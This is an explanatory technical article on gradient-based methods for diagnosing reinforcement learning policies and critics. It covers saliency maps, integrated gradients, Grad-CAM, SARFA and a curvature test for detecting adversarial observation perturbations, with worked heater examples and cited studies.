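# Gradient-based diagnosis of reinforcement learning policies and critics

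## Policies, critics and the derivatives that can be taken of them

Gradient-based diagnosis is a group of methods for finding where, when and why a trained reinforcement learning agent is likely to fail, by differentiating the agent's neural networks. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward in future. In many systems, one network, the policy, chooses the actions, and a second network, the critic, is trained beside it to predict how much reward is still to come. Both networks are differentiable, so anyone with access to their weights can compute how strongly an action or a predicted reward would respond to a small change in the agent's observations, its actions or the networks themselves.

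One reason to want such methods is that engineers do not yet trust these agents with everything the agents can do in simulation. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, compared four deep reinforcement learning algorithms with a classical controller on tasks that included flying a quadrotor drone. They note that success in games and simulators has not yet led to wide industrial use, and they say a key obstacle is the lack of a clear, quantified account of what the learned controllers can and cannot do.

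### The learning loop, the policy and the critic

A heating controller, for example, reads the room temperature every few minutes, sets the power of a heater, and waits for the room to respond. The reading is the observation and the power setting is the action. The state is the full situation, including things that no sensor reports, such as the heat stored in the walls. Many algorithms assume that the observation and the state are the same, which is true when the sensors measure everything that matters.

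The reward scores each step. Agyei and colleagues use the negative of a standard control-engineering cost, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. A version for the heater would be

$$r = -(\text{gap}^2 + 0.5\,\text{power}^2),$$

with the gap to the target in degrees and the power in kilowatts. At 18 degrees, with a target of 20 and the heater at 1 kW, the reward is −(4 + 0.5) = −4.5.

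A policy maps an observation to a single action, usually written $\mu(s)$, or to probabilities over actions, usually written $\pi(a\mid s)$. The return $G$ is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return isn't known when the agent acts, so learning algorithms work with expected values. $V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy would choose it, and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. A critic is a learned estimate of $V$ or $Q$.

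Suppose the critic's estimate for the room at 18 degrees is $Q(s,a) = -10-(a-1.6)^2$, where $a$ is the heater's power in kW. If the policy currently chooses 1 kW, then V at this state is −10.36. Choosing 1.6 kW would have an advantage of 0.36, although its immediate reward is worse (−5.28 against −4.5). Higher rewards later more than make up the difference, because the room spends less time cold.

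Actor-critic training improves the policy (the "actor") and the critic together. In a typical version, the critic learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, the resulting reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared difference between the prediction $Q(s,a)$ and the target $r+\gamma Q(s',\mu(s'))$, which is the reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the policy's weights in a direction that raises the return as estimated by the critic.

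### Training already differentiates the critic

If an agent has only a few possible actions, an algorithm can evaluate Q for each and pick the best. A heater has a continuous dial and a robot arm has several, and a search over all settings at every step is slow. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, took a cheaper route and moved the policy a little way in the direction in which Q rises. For a deterministic policy $\mu_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the gradient of the expected return is

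$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right],$$

where the average on the right runs over the states that the agent visits, with later visits discounted. This is the chain rule. The factor $\nabla_a Q$, the action gradient, gives the change in predicted return for a small change in the action. The factor $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta$ gives the change in the action for a small change in the weights.

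Suppose the heater's policy has a single weight, so that power = $\theta$ × gap, with $\theta = 0.5$. At 18 degrees the gap is 2, and the policy sets the power to 1 kW. The action gradient there is −2(1 − 1.6) = 1.2 units of return per kilowatt, and the derivative of the power with respect to $\theta$ is the gap, 2, so their product is 2.4. A learning step of size 0.05 raises $\theta$ to 0.62. At the same temperature, the heater now runs at 1.24 kW, closer to the 1.6 kW at which the critic's estimate is highest. In practice, an algorithm averages this product over many states before each update.

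Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but Silver and colleagues proved that the formula needs no term for this. Researchers had previously believed that a deterministic policy gradient either did not exist or required a model of the environment. In *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) then made the same update stable enough for deep networks and trained agents on more than 20 simulated physics tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to driving a car. Their algorithm, DDPG, is one of the four that Agyei and colleagues tested.

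Training for this family of agents computes the action gradient at every update, so the gradient partly shapes the policy. The older policy gradient for probabilistic policies instead multiplies the derivative of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the weights by $Q(s,a)$, so it uses the critic's value but not its derivative with respect to the action. PPO, a widely used algorithm, does the same with an estimated advantage in place of Q. An agent of this kind may have learned only V, which does not take an action as input and so has no action gradient. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worked with one such algorithm and fitted a separate Q to recorded episodes solely to differentiate it. They did this after training, so that Q did not influence the behaviour it helps to explain.

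Even when training used the action gradient, the deterministic policy gradient theorem concerns the true Q, and the algorithm has only an approximation. Silver and colleagues warn that the gradient computed from this approximation may not follow the true gradient, and may not even be an ascent direction. Using the same derivative for diagnosis has the same problem.

### The same calculus with a different variable

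Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The algorithm averages them over a batch of experience, uses the result to update the network, and then discards it. To explain a decision, the analyst normally freezes the weights, picks a moment in an episode, and differentiates with respect to something else: the observation, an action, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), or the influence of a past training example. Both kinds of derivative are computed by backpropagation, the standard procedure for neural networks. In the heater example, the derivative of power with respect to room temperature is −0.5 kW per degree. An engineer with a faulty thermometer could use that number to estimate how much the error changes the heater's power, though it would not help improve the controller.

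Some quantities cannot be differentiated directly. For example, a game-playing agent that must press one of nine buttons cannot change its choice by a small amount. Shefin and colleagues therefore replace the discrete choice with a continuous mixture of the options while they compute the derivatives.

### Four choices that define a diagnostic

Every method in this field comes from four decisions, and two methods that produce similar-looking scores can differ in any of them.

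The output is the quantity whose change we want to measure. The derivative of an action or its probability shows how the decision changes, while the derivative of V or Q shows how the expected return changes. A common choice of output is the commitment cost, which is the negative log-probability that a policy gives to its most likely action. It is about 0.11 when that action has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5.

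The analyst also chooses which variable to differentiate with respect to. Differentiating an output with respect to the observation gives a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its influence on that output. In a team of agents, a critic may take every agent's action as input, so an analyst can differentiate one agent's Q-value with respect to a teammate's action.

A first derivative gives the slope of a function, and a second derivative measures how fast that slope changes. The order matters because a function with a gentle slope can still change sharply a short distance away, and only the curvature, or a step large enough to reach the change, would reveal it. Second derivatives take much more computation, however. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 input values, and the full matrix of second derivatives for it has about 151 million entries. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen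 (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, avoid building that matrix. They nudge the observation, measure how much the commitment cost changes, and subtract the change that the gradient predicted. The result is the Taylor remainder, a measure of curvature that takes only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy.

Pooling over time combines the numbers from each step into a summary of an episode. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and spread of the remainder over an undisturbed run and flag any later state that lies too many standard deviations from that mean. Shefin and colleagues average the size of a critic derivative over the interval between one agent's alarm and the next. Averaging sizes instead of signed values can change the result. If the heater's action gradient is 1.2 at one step and −1.2 at the next, the signed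 average is zero, but the average size is 1.2.

| Tool | Output | With respect to | Order | Pooling over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policy gradient (for training) | Expected return | Policy weights | First | Average over visited states |
| Saliency map of the policy | Action score or probability | Observation | First | Usually none; one map per step |
| Fragility test of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | Commitment cost | Observation | Second, through the Taylor remainder | Comparison of each step with a baseline run |
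| Influence between teammates, in Shefin and colleagues | Negative of one agent's Q | A teammate's action | First | Average size over a window |
| Amplification between teammates, in Shefin and colleagues | Negative of one agent's Q | A teammate's action | Second, along the gradient | Share of steps with large influence and positive curvature |
| Value attribution in a hidden layer | V | Activations | First, summed along a path | None; viewed frame by frame |
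| Influence functions | Trained weights, and through them behaviour | Emphasis on one training example | First, computed with second derivatives of the training loss | None; a ranking of examples |

### What counts as a diagnosis

Explanation is broader than diagnosis. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. He also reports that the field has no agreed way of classifying its methods. Many of these methods reassure or inform a user when the agent is working well, whereas a diagnostic is meant to locate problems. For Shefin and colleagues, who study teams of agents, that means finding which agent failed first, why a different agent may have shown the first symptoms, and by what route the failure spread.

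*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a single-agent case, CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers went through some of the failures frame by frame, using a display of which objects were raising or lowering V. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw. The network had no memory, so it could not account for the hidden saw, and the agent drifted so far right in mid-air that it could not avoid hitting it. In another frame, the predicted chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% and then recovered, because the network had mistaken the agent's own crouching figure for a saw. This error was too brief to affect play, so the score alone would not have revealed the defect in the critic.

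### Three things a sensitivity score might be asked to support

The most modest claim is a local fact about the network, such as "At this observation, one more degree lowers the heater's power by half a kilowatt." Computing the derivative is enough to establish this claim, but it holds only for small changes around that observation.

A derivative alone cannot establish what caused a policy's behaviour. Suppose the heater cannot exceed 3 kW and the room has fallen to 5 degrees. The policy's formula gives 7.5 kW, but the heater runs at its limit. One degree more or less makes no difference, so the derivative of power with respect to temperature is exactly zero. A saliency map would mark the thermometer as irrelevant, even though the cold is why the heater is on full. Hilton and colleagues had a related concern that a plain gradient, taken at one point, does not show how the sensitivity changes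 on the way there. They therefore used integrated gradients, which sums the gradient along a straight line from zero activation to the actual one.

Summing gradients along a path gives a better score, but it does not make the score evidence about causes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem for language models. They distinguish claims about association (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B), and argue that evidence for one kind does not justify claims of the next kind. A gradient is more than a correlation, because it gives the exact effect of an infinitesimal intervention on the network's input with everything else held fixed. However, most questions about an agent's behaviour concern changes of ordinary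 size, whose effects also depend on how the environment responds.

Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove the feature that their display had linked to saws, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid saws. But the edited agent must still have been detecting saws by some other means, because saws caused failures in 32.20% of levels when the researchers left the network unedited and made the saws invisible.

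The most demanding claim is that the score gives a person a usable reason, but even a correct decomposition can mislead. Hilton and colleagues found that a saw sometimes contributed positively to V. Their best guess was that when objects tend to appear together, the network can split the credit between them in odd ways. If the end of a level ought to add two percentage points to V, the network might add three for the coin and subtract one for the long wall beside it. The total and each part would be correct, but a reader who concluded that the network treats walls as dangerous would be wrong.

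Testing whether an explanation helps people requires human subjects. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2018) used saliency maps to examine whether game-playing agents were acting for the right reasons, and reported that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), the evidence was a survey of 31 students. Such a survey can establish that an explanation is clear, but a different experiment is needed to measure its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the network computes. In the usual test that Cheng and colleagues describe, which involves no human subjects, researchers remove the features that an explanation marked as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls.

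## Which observations move the action: first derivatives of the policy

The input gradient of a policy is the list of derivatives of one of its outputs with respect to each number in the observation. For an observation $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ and a chosen output $f(s)$, it predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$:

$$f(s+\delta)-f(s)\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}\,\delta_j .$$

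The sign of each derivative gives the direction of the effect, and its size gives the strength. Backpropagation computes all $n$ derivatives in a single backward pass, even when the observation is a screen with thousands of pixels. The simplest saliency map overlays their absolute values on the observation. A policy with several outputs, such as one for a robot arm with seven motors, has one list of derivatives per output, which together form a matrix called the Jacobian.

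### Choosing the output

A heater with a continuous dial has an obvious output to differentiate, its power. A policy over discrete actions offers more than one. Its network computes a raw score $z_a$, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The derivative of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_j}=\pi(a\mid s)\left[\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial s_j}-\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial s_j}\right].$$

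The bracket compares the feature's effect on this action's logit with its average effect on all the logits. Suppose a brighter screen raises every logit by the same amount. A gradient map of the chosen action's logit would mark brightness as important, even though the action probabilities would not change. The gradient of the probabilities would correctly be zero. The gradient of the difference between the top two actions' logits also avoids this problem, because effects common to both logits cancel.

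*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* presents separate maps for the policy and the value estimate V, which usually highlight very different regions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, a strong agent digs a tunnel through the wall. The critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall as the tunnelling began, and kept highlighting it for about 70 frames. The policy's map came to centre on the ball and the paddle during training, so the critic's map would have been a misleading explanation of the next paddle movement.

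### The ranking depends on the units

Suppose the heater's policy also reads the price of electricity $p$, in euros per kilowatt-hour, and sets

$$\text{power}=0.5\,(20-T)-4\,(p-0.30).$$

The derivative is −0.5 kW per degree for temperature and −4 kW per euro for price, so price looks eight times as important. If an engineer records the price in cents instead, the heater behaves the same, but the price derivative becomes −0.04 kW per cent and temperature looks more than twelve times as important.

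The remedy is to multiply each derivative by how much its feature normally varies, for example by the feature's standard deviation over a set of ordinary episodes.

| | Temperature | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient, price in euros | 0.5 kW per degree | 4 kW per euro |
| Size of gradient, price in cents | 0.5 kW per degree | 0.04 kW per cent |
| Normal variation | 2 degrees | 0.05 euros, or 5 cents |
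| Gradient times normal variation | 1 kW | 0.2 kW |

The last row is the same in either unit, and both entries are in kilowatts. But it reflects ordinary operation, so a sensor whose reading hardly changes on a normal day gets a low score, even if a fault could send that reading far outside the normal range. An engineer worried about faults should scale by the size of the fault instead.

An industrial application shows why the scale matters even when the inputs have no physical units. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy in simulation to run up to three air compressors for a tool factory. On one representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. The policy observes the pressure in the system, a forecast of air demand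 for the next one to five steps of five seconds, and the current level of each compressor. To rank these inputs, the researchers generated 800 random states and averaged the absolute gradient over them:

$$G_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right| .$$

Pressure affected the action most in all four tested versions of the system, followed by the first forecast value. The compressor levels had little effect. This order makes sense because pressure reflects any imbalance between supply and demand.

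Bezold and colleagues caution that the scores show relative importance and don't translate into physical units. The inputs were normalised but covered different ranges. In one three-compressor version, the pressure input varied between about −0.3 and 0.3, while the forecast input went up to about 1. A score per unit of input therefore favours pressure. The researchers also computed SHAP values, which divide an output among the inputs over the values those inputs take, and found a smaller gap between pressure and the rest, perhaps partly because of the difference in ranges. Pressure came first under both methods, but in one version SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the first forecast value and the gradient did not.

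Averaging over random states also weights combinations that the factory never reaches as heavily as everyday ones. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which an engineer would want to check first, since a policy that raised output as pressure rose would be dangerous. Bezold and colleagues checked the sign separately by holding the pressure fixed, sweeping the forecast from zero to well beyond the compressors' capacity, and plotting the response. With several compressors, the output jumped each time the policy started another one. On the flat stretch before a jump, the gradient is close to zero, even though a slightly higher forecast would start a compressor. Averaging over many states helps only if enough of them fall on the steep parts.

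### Saturation

The gradient of an action's probability can also be close to zero where the policy is confident. Suppose a thermostat has two actions, on and off, and a target of 20 degrees, and the logit for "on" exceeds the logit for "off" by three times the gap to the target. With two actions, the formula above reduces to $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the derivative of the logit difference. At 20 degrees, the probability of "on" is 0.5 and changes at a rate of 0.75 per degree. At 18 degrees, the probability is 0.9975 and the rate is 0.0074 per degree, about a hundred times smaller. The gradient is this small even though temperature is the policy's only input and therefore fully determines the action probabilities.

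This effect, called saturation, is easy to miss in a single map. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ multiplies the derivatives of all features equally, so a map that software rescales to its own brightest point looks normal. But when an analyst compares or averages maps over an episode, the steps where the policy was uncertain dominate, and those where it was nearly deterministic contribute almost nothing. Taking the logarithm of the probability does not help, because its derivative also shrinks to zero as the probability approaches one. The logit difference, by contrast, has a slope of 3 at every temperature. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, and saturation is a likely reason.

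Using logits doesn't help when the saturation is inside the network or in the action itself, as with the heater stuck at its 3 kW limit in a room at 5 degrees. Several methods modify the gradient to deal with this and other defects.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The simplest modification multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, $s_j\,\partial f/\partial s_j$. The feature's units cancel, so the score is the same whether the price is in euros or cents. However, the score depends on where the scale has its zero. At 18 degrees Celsius, temperature scores 18 × (−0.5) = −9 kW. In kelvin, the same reading is 291.15 and the score is about −146 kW. If the network receives the deviation from the target, −2 degrees, the score is +1 kW, which is how much the cold adds to the heater's power.

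The deviation gives the useful answer because it measures the feature from a sensible reference point. Integrated gradients makes that choice explicit. The analyst picks a baseline observation $s'$, moves in a straight line from $s'$ to the actual observation $s$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j=(s_j-s'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}\bigl(s'+\alpha(s-s')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

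In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over tens or hundreds of points. The scores add up to $f(s)-f(s')$, the difference in output between the two observations, which a plain gradient does not guarantee.

For the heater at its limit, we use a baseline of 20 degrees, where the power is zero. As the temperature falls from 20 to 14 degrees, the power rises by 0.5 kW per degree, and from 14 to 5 it stays at 3 kW. The slope is −0.5 for six of the 15 degrees and zero for the other nine, so its average is −0.2. Multiplying this average by the change of −15 degrees gives 3 kW. Integrated gradients therefore attributes all of the heater's power to the cold, although the gradient at 5 degrees is zero.

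The result depends on the baseline. If the path started at 10 degrees, where the heater is also at its limit, temperature would score zero. Both scores are correct, since the cold explains why the heater is on, but the heater runs no harder at 5 degrees than at 10. For images, a common baseline is a black screen. Any black part of the picture then scores zero, whatever it means in the game, and the path runs through half-faded screens that the agent has never seen.

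### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad addresses noise. In many networks the slope changes abruptly from one observation to a nearly identical one, which makes maps speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the observation several times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

$$\text{SG}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_s f(s+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

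In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 copies with a standard deviation of 0.1.

In a room at 13.5 degrees, just inside the heater's limit, the plain gradient is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of one degree puts about 31% of the copies above 14 degrees, where the slope is −0.5, so SmoothGrad gives about −0.15 kW per degree. At 5 degrees, hardly any copy would reach the slope, and SmoothGrad would still give zero. It therefore helps only near the edge of the saturated region. The noise also has to suit the scale of each feature, which brings back the problem of units.

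Grad-CAM works on networks that process images with convolutional layers. The last such layer holds a stack of coarse grids, $A^1, A^2,\dots$, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM differentiates the chosen output with respect to every cell of these grids and averages the derivatives within each grid to get a weight $w_k$. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, sets negative results to zero, and stretches the outcome to the size of the image:

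$$\text{map}_{uv}=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Bigr),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Suppose that, for the action "up" in Pong, a grid that responds to the ball has weight 0.8 and a grid that responds to the opponent's paddle has weight −0.5. If both patterns appear with strength 2, the ball's cell scores 1.6, while the paddle's cell would score −1 and ends up at zero. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the action.

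Grad-CAM maps are smooth because their resolution is low. A typical network for Atari games reduces an 84 by 84 pixel screen to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 12 pixels wide, much larger than the ball in Pong. The method also needs a convolutional grid, so it can't be applied to a plain list of sensor readings like the one in the compressor study.

### Perturbation saliency takes a larger step

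Another way to measure a feature's influence is to change it substantially and run the policy again. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* introduced the best-known version for game-playing agents, because plain gradients produced poor saliency maps. The paper attributes this to the gradient's direction, which is the direction of the small change that most affects an output. That change usually looks like faint static, which never occurs in the game.

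The method blurs a small round patch of the current frame, with soft edges, and leaves the rest alone. If $z(I)$ is the list of logits for the original frame and $z(I')$ the list for the blurred one, the patch scores

$$S=\tfrac12\,\lVert z(I)-z(I')\rVert^2 .$$

For a very small blur, the difference inside the norm would be the gradient multiplied by the change in the pixels. Perturbation saliency is thus a finite-step version of the input gradient, restricted to one easily pictured kind of change, the loss of detail about what is where. A large enough step can also show an effect where saturation makes the gradient zero. For example, the capped heater's power falls by 3 kW if its thermometer reads 20 instead of 5.

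Larger steps take more computation than a gradient, which needs one backward pass. The researchers scored every fifth pixel along each side of an 80-by-80 frame, so they had to run the network on 256 blurred frames. The squared norm also removes the sign of the change. The result depends on the perturbation too. Blurring the middle of a large, evenly coloured area changes nothing, so the method cannot detect that a policy relies on that colour.

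One of the paper's findings depends on an interpretation that goes beyond the saliency scores. A Pong agent that won over 95% of its games had a winning shot that the built-in opponent could not return. Just before the shot, the map highlighted little apart from the agent's paddle, and the ball's score was close to zero. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent and had overfitted to it. That may be right, but the agent had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame. One would also expect a low score for the ball if the network had already computed the ball's course from earlier frames.

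### Effects that are not specific to the chosen action

The score $S$ adds up changes in the logits of all actions, so it highlights anything that affects any of them. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the best move traps two black pieces with a bishop. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight the queen, although it plays no part in the trap. These methods also highlight a black pawn because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

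Their correction, SARFA, needs only the Q-values of the actions before and after a feature is removed. It applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures how far the chosen action's share falls, $\Delta p$. An effect common to all actions cancels. It then looks at the remaining actions by themselves and measures how much their shares relative to one another have changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $K=1/(1+D)$, the score is the harmonic mean

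$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},$$

which is low when either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low.

Suppose an agent chooses "left" because its Q-values for left, right and stay are 2, 1 and 0.

| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action loses 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "left" loses 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.53 |
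| Only "stay" gains 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The first row corresponds to the queen, which SARFA removes completely. The last row corresponds to the pawn, which SARFA corrects much less, so it still scores nearly as high as a feature that directly supports the chosen action. The softmax also makes the scores depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but pushes the softmax shares towards zero and one, which changes the map.

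Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by giving fifteen puzzles to forty chess players of intermediate to strong club level. The players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA maps and 56.7% with no map. They did worse with either older kind of map than with none, solving 40.8% with maps from the blur method's formula and 24.6% with maps based on the change in the chosen action's Q-value. This is good evidence that unspecific maps mislead people. The moves came from the chess engine Stockfish, and a map that points to the right pieces will help a player whether or not it describes how the engine found the move, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what goes on inside an agent.

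### Following saliency through training

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a compressor policy after only five training iterations. The level of one compressor ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure, and they concluded that such analyses are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. Beylier and colleagues instead study the changes during training.

They trained agents with four algorithms on four Atari games and computed saliency at intervals on the same 50 labelled screens. For each object, such as the ball or the bricks, they added up the saliency of its pixels. They call an object's share of the total the agent's "attention" to it, a measure unrelated to the attention layers of language models. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's value backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among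 the neurons that feed into it. They repeated the key measurements with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method.

In Breakout, all the agents shifted attention to the ball and paddle early on, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, the agents trained with DQN and a variant, QR-DQN, which learn Q-values and pick the action with the highest one, gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks. The agents trained with PPO and A2C, which train a policy directly, gave the bricks about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward at some stages of training, while the PPO and A2C agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall did not affect any of the agents. QR-DQN reached about the same final score as PPO and A2C, so the ordinary training curve did not reveal this weakness.

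DQN stores old experience in a replay buffer and reuses it, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that this reuse was part of the cause. With small buffers, the DQN agents' attention to the bricks fell nearly to the level of PPO and A2C, and the agents coped better with the new colour. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and these runs used only three agents per setting.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that carried no reward. Saliency measurements showed that the agents still gave this ball some attention, and in a test where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Here too, a behavioural experiment confirmed a hypothesis drawn from the saliency measurements, which makes the conclusions much firmer than they would be from the maps alone.

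The four saliency methods agreed that the DQN agents relied on bricks, but SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did for PPO and A2C, perhaps because saliency from the ball and the score display spread into the wall. In the custom Pong games, the three alternatives to relevance propagation put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. Beylier and colleagues count relevance propagation's tighter focus on objects in its favour. But a method can draw neat outlines around objects whether or not the network relies on them, so the tighter focus shows only that the maps are easier to read. An object's size also affects its share of the saliency, as doubling the size of the ball raised its share even before training. Comparing agents with one another on fixed screens guards against such biases, since a bias of the method should affect all the agents in a similar way.

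### Sensitivity to internal features in robot models

The derivative can be taken with respect to visual features instead of pixels. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) uses this approach on robot policies that are built on video generators and predict future video and the robot's actions together. These policies learn from demonstrations, not rewards, but their actions are differentiable in the same way. The paper adds visual features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, and examines how strongly the actions depend on them under four ways of connecting the encoder to the policy.

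The policy outputs 32 steps of seven numbers each, and the features from two cameras amount to 401,408 numbers, so the full Jacobian has about 90 million entries. To estimate its overall size without building it, the researchers multiply the $d$ outputs in a group by random signs, scale by $1/\sqrt d$, add them up, and backpropagate the sum. With two outputs whose gradients are $g_1$ and $g_2$, the squared length of the resulting gradient is either $\lVert g_1+g_2\rVert^2/2$ or $\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2/2$. The average of the two is $(\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2)/2$, because the cross terms cancel. For each state, the researchers average eight or sixteen random draws per group of outputs.

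The actions for moving and rotating the gripper were most sensitive to the DINOv3 features when the researchers stacked those features as extra channels on the policy's own image representation. All four designs received the same raw features, so differences in units cannot explain the difference in sensitivity. The stacked design also had the highest success rate on a robustness benchmark, averaging 81.5% over thirteen encoders, 5.1 percentage points above the next best design. The sensitivity measurement covers only nine moments from three recorded tasks, with one trained model per design. It is consistent with the idea that stacking works well because the policy makes more use of the features, but it doesn't establish that.

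A highly sensitive policy can still tolerate image noise. With DINOv3 features, the channel design succeeded in 86.0% of episodes with noisy images, compared with 69.0% to 77.9% for the other three designs. The Jacobian starts at the encoder's output, so it doesn't measure how much noise the encoder removes. If the encoder filters out much of the noise, even a sensitive policy has little to react to.

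## When a decision is fragile: curvature of the policy's cost

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's fragility test measures how sharply a policy's commitment cost curves around an observation, and it needs no critic or reward signal. They developed it to detect adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an observation that are optimised to make the policy choose a different action.

### A cost that leaves out the task

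The commitment cost of an observation $s$ is the cross-entropy between a target distribution $\tau$ and the policy:

$$J(s,\tau)=-\sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The target puts all its weight on the greedy action $a^*$, the policy's most probable action at the observation under examination, $s_0$. The other terms vanish, leaving $J=-\log\pi(a^*\mid s)$. The target stays fixed as $s$ varies, so $J$ keeps rising as the policy moves away from its original decision, even if another action becomes the most probable.

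$J$ measures how firmly the policy favours an action, whether or not the action is good. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen call it the cost of a state, and Shefin and colleagues also call it a policy-gradient cost. Both names suggest a connection with the return, but the formula contains no reward. A thermostat that switches the heating off in a freezing room with 99% probability has a cost of only 0.01, while a delivery robot that picks each of two equally good routes with 50% probability has a cost of 0.69.

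### From random noise to the Taylor remainder

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen start with a simpler test, which they call first-order. It adds a little random noise $\eta$ to the observation and records the change in cost, $K=J(s_0+\eta,\tau)-J(s_0,\tau)$. If the cost were linear over such short distances, $K$ would be close to $\nabla J\cdot\eta$, so it would average zero at every observation and only its spread would depend on the gradient. A detector that sees one value at a time would have trouble telling apart two distributions that differ only in spread.

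In the experiments, however, the average of $K$ differed clearly between undisturbed and perturbed observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen concluded that the straight-line approximation fails even for small steps. In the Taylor expansion of a smooth cost, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, the gradient term cancels on average, and the average of $K$ is about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \partial^2 J/\partial s_j^2$. The first-order test therefore partly measures curvature, mixed with random variation from the gradient.

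The second-order test subtracts the gradient's contribution, which leaves the Taylor remainder,

$$R(s_0,\eta)=J(s_0+\eta,\tau)-J(s_0,\tau)-\nabla J(s_0,\tau)\cdot\eta\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\eta^{\top}H\,\eta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ with respect to the observation. Instead of random noise, the test uses the sign of the gradient. It moves every input by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the cost. One gradient and two evaluations are cheap enough to compute at every step of an episode.

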